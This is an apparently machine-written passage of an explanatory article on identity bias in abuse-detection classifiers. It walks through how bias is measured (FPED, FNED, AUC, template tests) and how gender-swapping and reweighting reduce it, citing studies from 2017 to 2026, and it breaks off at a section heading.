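# Gender-Swapping and Reweighting as Ways to Reduce Identity Bias in Text Classifiers

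## How classifiers learn to distrust identity words, and how the gaps are measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments. Engineers build them with machine learning. They collect thousands of texts, have people label each one as abusive or harmless, and let an algorithm adjust a statistical model until its output agrees with the labels. The model has access to the words but not the labellers' reasons, and any word that appears more often in abusive texts than in harmless ones helps it reproduce the labels. These words include insults and, in many datasets, identity terms, which are words that name or imply a social group, such as "woman", "he", "gay" and "Muslim". In the most common form of identity bias, a classifier treats an identity term as evidence of abuse and flags harmless remarks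 by and about the people it names.

Two of the remedies, gender-swapping and reweighting, work on the training data. Gender-swapping adds copies of the texts with male and female words exchanged and the labels kept, so that both kinds of words are equally common under each label. Reweighting leaves the texts unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts in training, so that label and identity are statistically independent. Choosing between them requires knowing where the bias comes from and how researchers measure it, and the measures need to be interpreted with some care.

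### From skewed data to a skewed classifier

The standard case comes from Wikipedia. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, on a neural network that scored comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages for toxicity, roughly the kind of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high score. The cause lay in the training data, where "gay" occurs in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted the same dataset the other way round: 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, against 9.6% of all comments. Bayes' theorem turns one count into the other:

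$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}\approx\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

Odds show more clearly how much the word "gay" can help a classifier predict toxicity. For a comment picked at random, the odds of toxicity are 0.096 to 0.904, or about 1 to 9. For a comment that contains "gay", they are 0.574 to 0.426, a little better than even. The word multiplies the odds by almost 13, and a simple classifier that adds up evidence word by word would give it that weight whatever the sentence meant. The counts below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

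| Identity term | Comments containing it | Share toxic | Factor on the odds of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | 12.7 |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | 4.9 |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | 2.6 |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | 1.6 |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | 1.4 |
| all comments | 159,686 | 9.6% | 1.0 |

A neural network is more complex and could in principle learn that "gay" goes with abuse in some phrases and not in others, as Dixon and colleagues acknowledge, but it needs examples to do so. Only about 370 of the dataset's roughly 144,000 harmless comments contain the word, so getting all of them wrong would barely raise the network's overall error. The network was also sensitive to length, and toxic comments tend to be short, which makes the problem worse for a very short text like "I am a gay man".

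A few terms are less common in toxic comments than in comments overall. "Bisexual," for example, appears in 0.03% of all comments and 0.01% of toxic ones. That 0.01% is only one or two comments, which is too few to be good evidence that the word weakly predicts a non-toxic comment.

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) found a similar result with a classifier trained on sexist tweets, which flagged "You are a good woman" as sexist. The dataset's creators had searched Twitter for terms common in sexist talk, such as "feminazi", and experts had labelled the results. Tweets found this way are often about women, and harmless tweets that mention women are scarce among them.

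Dixon and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from unfairness, by which they mean harm to people, because the same classifier can have opposite effects in different uses. If a site deletes every comment above a certain score, people who write the word "gay" lose their comments. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the ones they approve, the same people's comments appear sooner than everyone else's.

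### Error rates, AUC and the equality differences

Let $Y=1$ stand for a text that is truly abusive, $\hat Y=1$ for a text that the classifier flags, and $Z$ for the identity that the text mentions. A classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each has its rate:

$$\text{FPR}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0),\qquad \text{FNR}=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1)$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive texts that it misses. $\text{FPR}_z$ and $\text{FNR}_z$ are the same rates among texts that mention group $z$. Too high an $\text{FPR}_z$ makes it hard for members of the group to talk about themselves, and too high an $\text{FNR}_z$ means that abuse of them stays up.

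Equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, demands that both rates be the same for every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,Z=z)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0,1 \text{ and every } z$$

Trained classifiers hardly ever meet it exactly, so Dixon and colleagues measured how far they fall short. The false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED) add up each group's distance from the overall rate:

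$$\text{FPED}=\sum_z\left|\text{FPR}_z-\text{FPR}\right|,\qquad \text{FNED}=\sum_z\left|\text{FNR}_z-\text{FNR}\right|$$

If two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.10, the overall rate is 0.20. Each group's rate differs from it by 0.10, so the FPED is 0.20. With two groups, the FPED always equals the difference between their rates, because the overall rate lies between them.

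Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as flagged. Error rates depend on that choice. Dixon's team set it for each model at the point where the false positive rate and the false negative rate were equal on ordinary comments. The AUC, short for area under the curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random abusive text $X_1$ gets a higher score $s$ than a random harmless text $X_0$:

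$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(X_1)>s(X_0)\big)$$

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The AUC can miss bias, as Dixon and colleagues showed with an invented classifier that gives inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic or not. The AUC is 0.93 within the comments on short people, and equally high within the comments on tall and on average people. It drops to 0.79 when all the comments are pooled, because harmless comments containing "short" now outrank toxic comments about others. Computing the AUC separately for each group would therefore miss the bias, and the pooled AUC doesn't show which group is affected.

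### Why the original test set will not do

Engineers normally test a classifier on texts held back from training. Park and colleagues object that these texts have the same skewed distribution as the training texts. On the Wikipedia data, a rule that flags every comment containing "gay" is correct for 57.4% of those comments, while a rule that passes them all is correct for 42.6%, so the biased rule scores higher. The word also appears in only about one comment in 180, so even large errors on those comments would barely change the overall score. The network that flagged "I am a gay man" had an AUC of 0.960 on held-back comments.

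Sorting the held-out comments by identity term and comparing false positive rates should reveal a large bias, but some terms appear in too few harmless comments for a reliable estimate. The Wikipedia test set has 31,866 comments. If the split was even, about 74 of them are harmless and contain "gay", and about 18 are harmless and contain "Mexican". One more mistake among 18 comments moves the rate by more than five percentage points. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) addressed this problem with a large new collection of real comments, in which crowd workers had marked the identities mentioned, and with measures that need no threshold. A gap found among real comments is called an observational gap. A counterfactual gap appears when only the identity term in a text changes. For example, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification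 through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that "Some people are gay" was rated toxic and "Some people are straight" was not.

Researchers have usually measured these gaps with a template test set. They write sentence frames with an empty slot, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some abusive ("I hate all ___"), and put every identity term into every frame. Dixon's team made 77,000 such sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same frames, each has the same share of toxic sentences, and the identity term no longer predicts the label ($P(Y\mid Z)=P(Y)$). Using the term therefore does not help a classifier predict the label, and if its error rates differ between two terms, only the terms themselves can be the cause.

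Such a set also settles, for its own sentences, a quarrel between definitions of fairness. Statistical parity asks that the classifier flag the same share of texts in every group, and predictive parity that the same share of the flagged texts be truly abusive. On data where the groups' base rates differ (the base rate is the share of a group's texts that really are abusive), these demands generally conflict with equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues prove that where identity does not predict the label, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds satisfies the other two as well. For statistical parity the proof takes one line:

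$$P(\hat Y\mid Z)=\sum_y P(\hat Y\mid Y=y,Z)\,P(Y=y\mid Z)=\sum_y P(\hat Y\mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)=P(\hat Y)$$

Park and colleagues tested for gender bias with 1,152 template sentences, arranged in 576 male and female pairs. They trained nine classifiers on the sexist tweets, one for each combination of three network designs and three ways of representing words. AUC was between 0.854 and 0.906 on held-out tweets but fell to between 0.536 and 0.661 on the templates, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. FPED ranged from 0.136 to 0.365, and every classifier was biased against the female words.

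They then trained the same nine combinations on 60,000 tweets that another team had collected more systematically and labeled for abuse in general. FPED never rose above 0.045, and the template AUC was at least 0.85. This is fairly good evidence that most of the bias came from the data, though the two datasets differ in size, balance and task, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. Pre-trained word vectors, which represent a word by the words that appear near it in a large body of text, also contributed to the bias, widening the gaps on the sexist tweets. Replacing random vectors with ones trained on Wikipedia raised one design's FPED from 0.136 to 0.284.

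Template sentences are short and stilted, unlike what people post online. Zhang and colleagues padded theirs with neutral sentences to an average of 17.5 words, which fixes only the length.

### How the equality differences mislead

A classifier that gives every text the same answer scores zero on both FPED and FNED. If it flags everything, for example, the false positive rate is 1 and the false negative rate is 0, both overall and for every group. Zhang and colleagues warn about this and therefore report AUC beside the gaps. Less extreme classifiers can have the same problem. Among the nine that Park and colleagues trained on sexist tweets, the one with the smallest FPED and FNED also has the lowest template AUC, 0.536, so it may have looked fair because it was close to guessing.

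The FPED also doesn't show which group bears the errors. If the two groups in the example above swap their rates of 0.10 and 0.30, the FPED is still 0.20. Raising the lower rate to 0.30 brings the FPED to zero, even though the classifier now flags more harmless texts and neither group is better off. Reporting the signed difference $\text{FPR}_z-\text{FPR}$ for each group shows where the errors fall. When Zhang and colleagues did this for a classifier trained on 1.8 million comments from news sites, sentences with "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" stood out as wrongly flagged. With "straight", the classifier made the opposite error, too often passing abusive sentences as harmless.

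Finally, the sum grows with the number of groups. For an uncorrected classifier, Zhang and colleagues report an FPED of 7.413 on the Wikipedia data and 0.147 on the sexist tweets. The first figure is about fifty times the second, but this doesn't mean fifty times as much bias, because the first adds up 50 identity terms and the second only two. The average distance from the overall rate per group is 0.148 on the Wikipedia data and 0.074 on the tweets, a factor of two, and even that comparison is loose because the frames and the training data differ. Dixon and colleagues print the Wikipedia figure as 74.13, which no single classifier could reach, since each of the fifty or so terms adds at most 1 to the sum. They trained every model ten times and apparently added up all ten runs.

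### Identity bias in the classifiers of 2026

The networks in these experiments are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the best-known product of this line of work is about to shut down. Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, opened in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 research papers that use or study it. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says the service will end on December 31, 2026, and gives as a reason that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool. General language models, which a site instructs in plain words what to flag, are taking its place, as are moderation models built on them, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025)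 describes such systems as increasingly common in hate speech detection.

Identity bias has persisted in language models, even though they don't learn what counts as abuse from a few thousand labelled tweets. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. They found that the services often rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and flag too much of what people write about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people.

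*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested language models directly on real comments, using a sum much like FPED, in percentage points. Qwen3-8B, a small open model working from instructions alone, scored 0.07 across two genders and 42.05 across three religions. Deviations above and below a plain average cancel out, so one of the three religions must lie about 21 points from that average, but the sum doesn't show which one or in which direction. An older type of network that the same team trained on labelled comments did much better on religion, scoring 5.77. It also classified 86% of the comments on religion correctly, against 66% for Qwen3-8B. Much larger language models may well do better than Qwen3-8B.

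In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent language models on 421 sentence frames from HateCheck, a published test suite for hate speech classifiers. Each frame had seven versions that differed only in the group named. In the tests, run in September 2026, all four models scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed. Wang and Song then calculated a signed gap for each group by subtracting the average error on the other six versions of a frame from the error on that group's version, and averaging the differences over all frames.

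Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful frames when they were about women, compared with about three for a typical other group. In its stated reasons, Hy4 attributed "I really can't stand women like you" to personal dislike of one individual, but attributed the same sentence with "trans people" in place of "women" to hatred of a group.

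Gaps in false positives mostly shrank when the wording was the same for every group. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With identical wording, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Much of the original difference came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

The word "woman" made the tweet classifiers flag too much harmless text, whereas two of these models flag too little abuse when the word appears. Wang and Song note that classifiers trained on labelled hate speech already missed abuse of women in 2021, so this is less of a reversal than it seems. The bias is also not universal. GLM's gap for women was 1.6 points, and the fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two of the statements about women. All four models come from Chinese providers, and the frames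 are artificial English sentences.

Wang and Song also tried to reduce the gaps by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The definition does not list immigrants, and with it in the instructions, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about them that it had caught before.

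## The case for gender-swapping

Park and colleagues had a shortage of harmless tweets about women. Gender-swapping makes up for such a shortage by altering tweets already in the dataset. A harmless tweet about a man becomes a harmless tweet about a woman, and a sexist tweet about a woman becomes a tweet about a man that is also labelled sexist.

### The procedure

An engineer starts with a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". A program copies each training text that contains a listed word and replaces every such word with its partner. It then adds the copy to the training data with the original's label, so nobody has to read it.

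Some gendered words have more than one counterpart. In "her teacher was proud of her", the first "her" should become "his" and the second "him", so the program needs a part-of-speech tagger, which marks the grammatical role of each word. Not every implementation includes one. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a software package for reducing bias in language models, demonstrates swapping with a list that pairs "his" with "hers". Without a grammatical check, that list would turn "his teacher" into "hers teacher".

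Names complicate gender-swapping, because swapping only the pronoun in "John went to his house" gives "John went to her house". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, replace names with neutral placeholders, so the copy reads "E1 went to her house". Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, leave a gendered word alone if it refers to a named person, which keeps Queen Elizabeth from becoming King Elizabeth. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, object that this can make the bias worse. If a text about Tom says "He is a successful and powerful executive", the program copies the sentence unchanged, and the data now link "he" and "executive" twice. Their program also swaps first names, using 2,500 pairs matched by how common each name is and how strongly it indicates gender.

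The engineer must also decide what to do with the originals. Two-sided swapping keeps both versions of each text, and one-sided swapping keeps only the swapped copies. Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed tossing a coin for each document to decide whether to keep the original or the swapped copy. The dataset then stays the same size, and its word counts look more natural than those of a fully duplicated corpus, where almost every word occurs an even number of times.

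### What swapping does to a small corpus

Suppose a dataset has 100 tweets that mention women, 60 of them sexist, and 100 that mention men, 10 of them sexist. Two-sided swapping adds to each group 100 altered copies of the other group's tweets. Each group then has 200 tweets, of which 60 + 10 = 70 are sexist.

| Training data | Mention women | Sexist | Mention men | Sexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
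| Originals only | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Originals and copies | 200 | 70 (35%) | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| Copies only | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Coin toss (on average) | 100 | 35 (35%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

Before the swap, the odds that a tweet was labeled sexist were 13.5 times higher if it contained a word like "woman" than if it contained a word like "man". After the swap, such words no longer help a classifier predict the label. The number of harmless tweets that mention women also rises from 40 to 130, without anyone having to find or label new ones.

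Keeping only the copies reverses the bias. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports a similar problem in language models that had already learned to associate professions with a gender. Further training on swapped sentences alone shifted these associations more than two-sided swapping did, but sometimes reversed them. The coin toss gives the right balance only on average. In the small corpus, the number of sexist tweets that mention women would typically be between about 31 and 39, rather than exactly 35.

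Two-sided swapping does more than equalize the two percentages. Let $X^-$ be a text without its gender words, $Z$ the gender it mentions and $\bar z$ the opposite of $z$. If $P$ is the distribution of the original corpus, the enlarged corpus has the distribution

$$P_{\text{swap}}(z,x^-,y)=\tfrac12\big[P(z,x^-,y)+P(\bar z,x^-,y)\big]$$

Exchanging $z$ and $\bar z$ leaves the right-hand side as it was. Every combination of remaining text and label therefore occurs equally often with female and with male words:

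$$P_{\text{swap}}(z\mid x^-,y)=\tfrac12\quad\text{and so}\quad P_{\text{swap}}(Y\mid X^-,Z)=P_{\text{swap}}(Y\mid X^-)$$

After swapping, gender is independent of the label and of everything else in the text. If 30 tweets about women and 2 about men contained the word "kitchen", 32 in each group now contain it. The best possible predictor for this corpus does not use the gender words, whatever the words around them.

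Lu and colleagues express this in terms of matched pairs, in which each training text appears twice with the same label and only the gender changed. Telling the two versions apart does not help a classifier reduce its training penalty. For a text labelled sexist, the usual penalty is $-\ln s$, where $s$ is the classifier's score. If the version about a woman gets 0.9 and the version about a man gets 0.5, the average penalty is 0.40. If both get 0.7, it is 0.36. Because the curve of $-\ln s$ bends upward, giving both versions the average of their two scores never raises the average penalty. The same is true of texts labelled harmless.

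All this applies only to the words on the list, and only if the swapped text still deserves its label. A name that the program does not swap stays as closely tied to the label as before. Swapping also doesn't correct the imbalance between tweets that contain gender words and tweets that don't. Suppose the dataset has another 200 tweets that mention neither women nor men, 20 of them sexist. Because they contain no words to swap, their rate stays at 10%, compared with 35% for tweets with gender words of either kind. A classifier could then wrongly flag "You are a good man" as readily as "You are a good woman", and its FPED would be zero.

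### From pronouns to sexist tweets

Gender-swapping comes from coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Zhao and colleagues found that in OntoNotes, the standard training data for this task, over 80% of the people identified by a gendered pronoun are male. Male mentions are also more than twice as likely as female ones to include a job title. They wrote test sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone known only by occupation, such as a nurse or a carpenter. On the harder sentences, a neural network scored 76.0 out of 100 when the right answer matched the occupation's gender stereotype and 49.4 when it did not.

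Replacing names with placeholders narrowed this gap from 26.6 points to 21.3, and adding the swapped texts then cut it to 5.9. The swapped texts barely affected the network's score on ordinary text, which fell from 66.4 to 66.2.

Lu and colleagues independently had the same idea and named it counterfactual data augmentation. They measured how much more readily a system linked an occupation to "he" than to "she". Swapping reduced this difference by 66% in one coreference system and by 68% in another, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The bias grew during training as the systems got better at their task, but it grew much less with swapping.

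In the same year, Park and colleagues brought the method to abuse detection, using the word pairs that Zhao and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. Their sexist-tweets dataset has about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. They trained three kinds of neural network on it:

- A convolutional network (CNN) compares short runs of three to five words with patterns it has learned, and keeps the strongest match for each pattern.
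- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) goes through the text word by word and updates a running summary.
- The third design, α-GRU, goes through the text in both directions and gives some words more weight than others, a technique known as attention.

All three started from word vectors trained on Google News. The test sentences were the 576 template pairs, which combine words such as "man" and "woman" with offensive words like "filthy" or inoffensive ones like "nice". The team set thresholds that made the two error rates equal and averaged every result over ten training runs.

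| Network | Training | Original AUC | Template AUC | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | unchanged | .906 | .635 | .305 | .263 |
| | swapped | .898 | .676 | .164 | .104 |
| | swapped, debiased vectors | .895 | .647 | .157 | .096 |
| GRU | unchanged | .887 | .633 | .301 | .254 |
| | swapped | .879 | .657 | .044 | .040 |
| | swapped, debiased vectors | .873 | .667 | .006 | .027 |
| α-GRU | unchanged | .890 | .631 | .315 | .306 |
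| | swapped | .879 | .667 | .114 | .098 |
| | swapped, debiased vectors | .877 | .689 | .067 | .059 |

Before swapping, the GRU flagged harmless sentences about women roughly 25 percentage points more often than the same sentences about men. Swapping reduced the difference to 4 points. It also cut FNED by 85% and FPED by 84% in the GRU, by 64% and 68% in the α-GRU, and by 46% and 60% in the CNN. Park's team suspects that the CNN and the α-GRU are more prone to bias because a few words can dominate the decision in both models.

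Template AUC rose in all three networks, so the gaps did not shrink as a result of the classifiers coming closer to guessing. Original AUC fell by about one point. Some loss was to be expected, because gender is a useful cue on the skewed held-out tweets.

### The claim of 90–98%

Park and colleagues state in their abstract that their methods reduce gender bias by 90–98%. That figure describes their best result, from a GRU that combined training on swapped tweets with debiased word vectors. These vectors are altered so that words such as "programmer" lie no closer to "man" than to "woman". The GRU's FNED fell from .301 to .006, or 98%, and its FPED from .254 to .027, or 89%. The same combination reduced the CNN's gaps by only 49% and 63%.

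Most of the improvement came from swapping. With debiased vectors alone, FPED rose in all three networks, from .263 to .337 in the CNN. This makes sense if the networks learned the bias from the labels, because training on skewed tweets can restore an association that debiasing removed from the vectors.

Even after swapping, the classifiers were poor at telling abusive templates from harmless ones, with template AUCs below .7. Gender bias can't be the main reason, since swapping had removed most of it. Part of the reason may be that the networks had learned to recognize sexism, whereas many of the abusive templates are general insults. When Park's team first trained the GRU on the 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general and then on the sexist tweets, without swapping, template AUC rose to .761, but FPED was still .181. All three remedies together gave the α-GRU a template AUC of .912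 and an FPED of .030, but lowered its original AUC by 3.5 points.

The results don't include separate error rates for women and men, so they can't show how much of the drop in the gap came from flagging fewer harmless sentences about women and how much from flagging more about men. The templates also favor the method, because they differ in the same kind of words that the program swapped. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) points out that most studies of swapping use only tests of this kind.

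### Cheap to use, and still in use

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes the popularity of gender-swapping to its simple implementation. It also notes two drawbacks, that the word list can be expensive to compile and that swapping doubles the training data. For abuse detection, the main advantage of swapping is that it saves on labeling, since collecting more harmless tweets about women would mean paying people to label them.

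In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022) used gender-swapping to train BERT and RoBERTa, two language models already trained on large amounts of general text, to detect sexism and toxicity. They found that some examples in the enlarged dataset did nothing for fairness or even harmed it. They ranked the swapped copies by how much the swap changed the model's output, kept the highest-ranking ones and a random selection of the originals, and got fairer classifiers from at most half of the enlarged dataset. This also addresses much of the complaint that swapping doubles the training data.

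More recent work applies swapping to the training of language models. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that swapping the pronouns in training documents about stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in models of two sizes. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), Parihar, Parde and colleagues use a larger language model to rephrase each swapped sentence with more context, so that it looks more like ordinary text.

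The idea also extends beyond gender, with mixed results. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) made 20,393 copies of 2,649 Dutch posts, replacing the social groups mentioned with others of the same kind. Further training on the copies raised a classifier's accuracy from 75% to 79%, though some of that gain may come from the larger amount of training data. The difference in error rates between groups fell from .53 to .36. Changing the group in harmless template sentences altered the classifier's output by .36 on average before the training and by .003 after it. For toxic sentences, the average change rose from .11 to .28.

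Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies caused the increase. The original classifier's gaps on toxic sentences may also have been small because it flagged nearly all of them. On real posts, the classifier caught 91% of the offensive ones before the training and 80% after.

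## The case for reweighting

Reweighting adds no sentences to the training data, so it can't add unrealistic ones. The training algorithm multiplies the penalty for error on each text by a weight, so a text with a weight of 2 counts as much as two identical copies. Zhang and colleagues derive the weights from an account of how a dataset becomes biased.

### A biased dataset as a skewed selection

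Zhang and colleagues assume an ideal distribution, $Q$, in which the identity a text mentions does not predict its label. In their account, the texts in the dataset come from $Q$ but with selection bias, meaning that some kinds of text are more likely than others to be included.

The small corpus of 200 tweets could have arisen this way. Imagine 400 tweets from the ideal distribution, half about women and half about men, with 35% of each half sexist. Collectors who look mainly for sexism against women might keep these:

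| Tweets | Ideal distribution | Collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| About women, sexist | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| About women, harmless | 130 | 40 | 31% |
| About men, sexist | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| About men, harmless | 130 | 90 | 69% |

To undo the selection, an engineer needs to know how likely each kind of tweet was to be included. Under four assumptions, the engineer can work this out from the collected tweets alone. Let $S=1$ mean that a text enters the dataset.

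1. The observed dataset consists of the selected texts, with their words and labels unchanged: $P(\cdot)=Q(\cdot\mid S=1)$.
2. In the ideal distribution, label and identity are independent: $Q(Y\mid Z)=Q(Y)$.
3. A text's chance of selection depends only on its label and the identity it mentions, and is never zero: $Q(S=1\mid X,Y,Z)=Q(S=1\mid Y,Z)>0$.
4. Selection does not change how common each identity is: $P(Z)=Q(Z)$.

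The imaginary collection meets all four assumptions. For example, women are the subject of half the tweets before and after collection. Real collections fit the assumptions less well, and searching for particular words, as was done to collect the sexist tweets, conflicts with the third.

### Why the weighted loss is the ideal loss

The weight that Zhang and colleagues propose is

$$w=\frac{Q(y)}{P(y\mid z)}$$

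The numerator is the share of texts with label $y$ in the ideal distribution, and the denominator is that label's share among the observed texts that mention identity $z$. For a harmless tweet about a woman, the weight is 0.65/0.40 = 1.625.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with these weights, the average penalty on the observed distribution equals the unweighted average penalty on the ideal one. This holds for any classifier and any way of measuring the penalty. The main work is to show that $w$ equals $Q(x,z,y)/P(x,z,y)$, the factor by which selection has made a text too rare or too common:

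1. $w=\dfrac{Q(y)}{Q(y\mid z,S=1)}$, because the observed texts are the selected ones.
2. $w=\dfrac{Q(y)\,Q(S=1\mid z)}{Q(S=1\mid z,y)\,Q(y\mid z)}$, by Bayes' theorem, which replaces the chance of a label given selection with the chance of selection given a label.
3. $w=\dfrac{Q(S=1)}{Q(S=1\mid z,y)}$. Label and identity are independent in the ideal distribution, so $Q(y\mid z)$ cancels $Q(y)$. Selection leaves the share of each identity unchanged, so $Q(S=1\mid z)$ is simply $Q(S=1)$.
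4. $w=\dfrac{Q(S=1)}{Q(S=1\mid x,z,y)}$, because the rest of the text has no influence on selection.
5. $w=\dfrac{Q(x,z,y)}{Q(x,z,y\mid S=1)}$, by Bayes' theorem again.
6. $w=\dfrac{Q(x,z,y)}{P(x,z,y)}$, again because the observed texts are the selected ones.

If $\Delta$ is the classifier's penalty on a text, the result follows in one line:

$$E_P[w\Delta]=\sum_{x,z,y}P(x,z,y)\,\frac{Q(x,z,y)}{P(x,z,y)}\,\Delta=\sum_{x,z,y}Q(x,z,y)\,\Delta=E_Q[\Delta]$$

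The expression in step 3 is the average chance of selection divided by the chance for this kind of text. In the imaginary collection, the collectors kept half of all tweets but only 40 of the 130 harmless ones about women. Dividing 1/2 by 40/130 gives 1.625, the same weight as before. Pollsters similarly count each young respondent more than once when too few young people answer. The method fails if a kind of text has no chance of selection, because the collection would then contain no examples of it, such as harmless tweets about women, to weight.

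The fourth assumption matters less than the others. Without it, each weight is off by the factor $P(z)/Q(z)$, which is the same for abusive and harmless texts that mention the same identity. The weighted data then contain too many or too few texts that mention that identity, but the share of those texts that are abusive is still correct. Since a classifier has access to the identity terms in the text, an ideal learner with unlimited data would reach the same predictions with or without the assumption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers may still be affected.

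### The same weight in an older form

The formula leaves $Q(y)$ open. Zhang and colleagues set it to $P(y)$, the label's share in the observed data, so that a dataset without bias gets a weight of 1 for every text. The weight then becomes

$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid z)}=\frac{P(z)\,P(y)}{P(z,y)}$$

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, had already used this weight for tables of personal data, without any theory of selection. For each combination of group and label, they divide the share of cases expected if group and label were independent by the actual share. In their example, an employer accepts two of five female applicants and four of five male applicants. If acceptance were independent of gender, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all applicants. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. The weights are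 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for accepted men and 2 for rejected men.

For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders copy some cases and drop others until the cells have the right sizes. They also show that deleting the sensitive information is not enough, because other columns can give the same information. A decision tree trained on census data predicted a high income for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women, and the difference was 16.7 points without the column for sex. Copying and dropping borderline cases reduced the difference to 3.3 points and accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

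Weights change a classifier's predictions in a simple way. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that in a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up evidence from each feature, they shift the log-odds of a positive label by a fixed amount for each group:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}-\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=0\mid z)}$$

This holds exactly only with plenty of data and a model of the right form. In the tweet corpus, the shift multiplies the odds of sexism by 0.36 for tweets about women and by 4.8 for tweets about men. Together these factors cancel the 13.5-fold difference in odds between the two groups. A tweet about a woman that would have scored 0.80 now scores 0.59. If the groups' base rates really differ, the same shift makes the classifier miss more cases in the group with the higher rate.

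Weights that restore independence may not be the best for every purpose. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) searched for alternatives on eleven datasets using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate weights and keeps the most successful. The search often found better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the formula did, mainly when the goal was equal rates of positive predictions. But it has to train a model for every candidate, while the formula needs only counts.

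### From a list of terms to a weighted loss

To use the method, an engineer needs only the biased dataset and a list of identity terms. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program finds the identity terms in each text and records them as $Z$.
2. It estimates $P(y\mid z)$, the chance of each label given those terms.
3. It divides $P(y)$ by this estimate to get the text's weight.
4. The engineer trains the classifier with every text's penalty multiplied by its weight, and uses the same weights on the validation data, the texts set aside for choosing between versions of the classifier. Without weights there, the engineer might choose the version that best reproduces the bias.

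Step 2 can be done by counting when there are two genders, but with fifty identity terms, many combinations occur only once or twice, too rarely for counts to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can draw on similar combinations. They split the data into several parts and estimate the probabilities for each part with a forest trained on the others, because a forest trained on a text's own label could partly reproduce that label instead of estimating how common it is for such texts.

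For the two larger datasets, Zhang and colleagues also include text length in $Z$, so the weights weaken the label's link to length as well as to identity.

### The two training sets side by side

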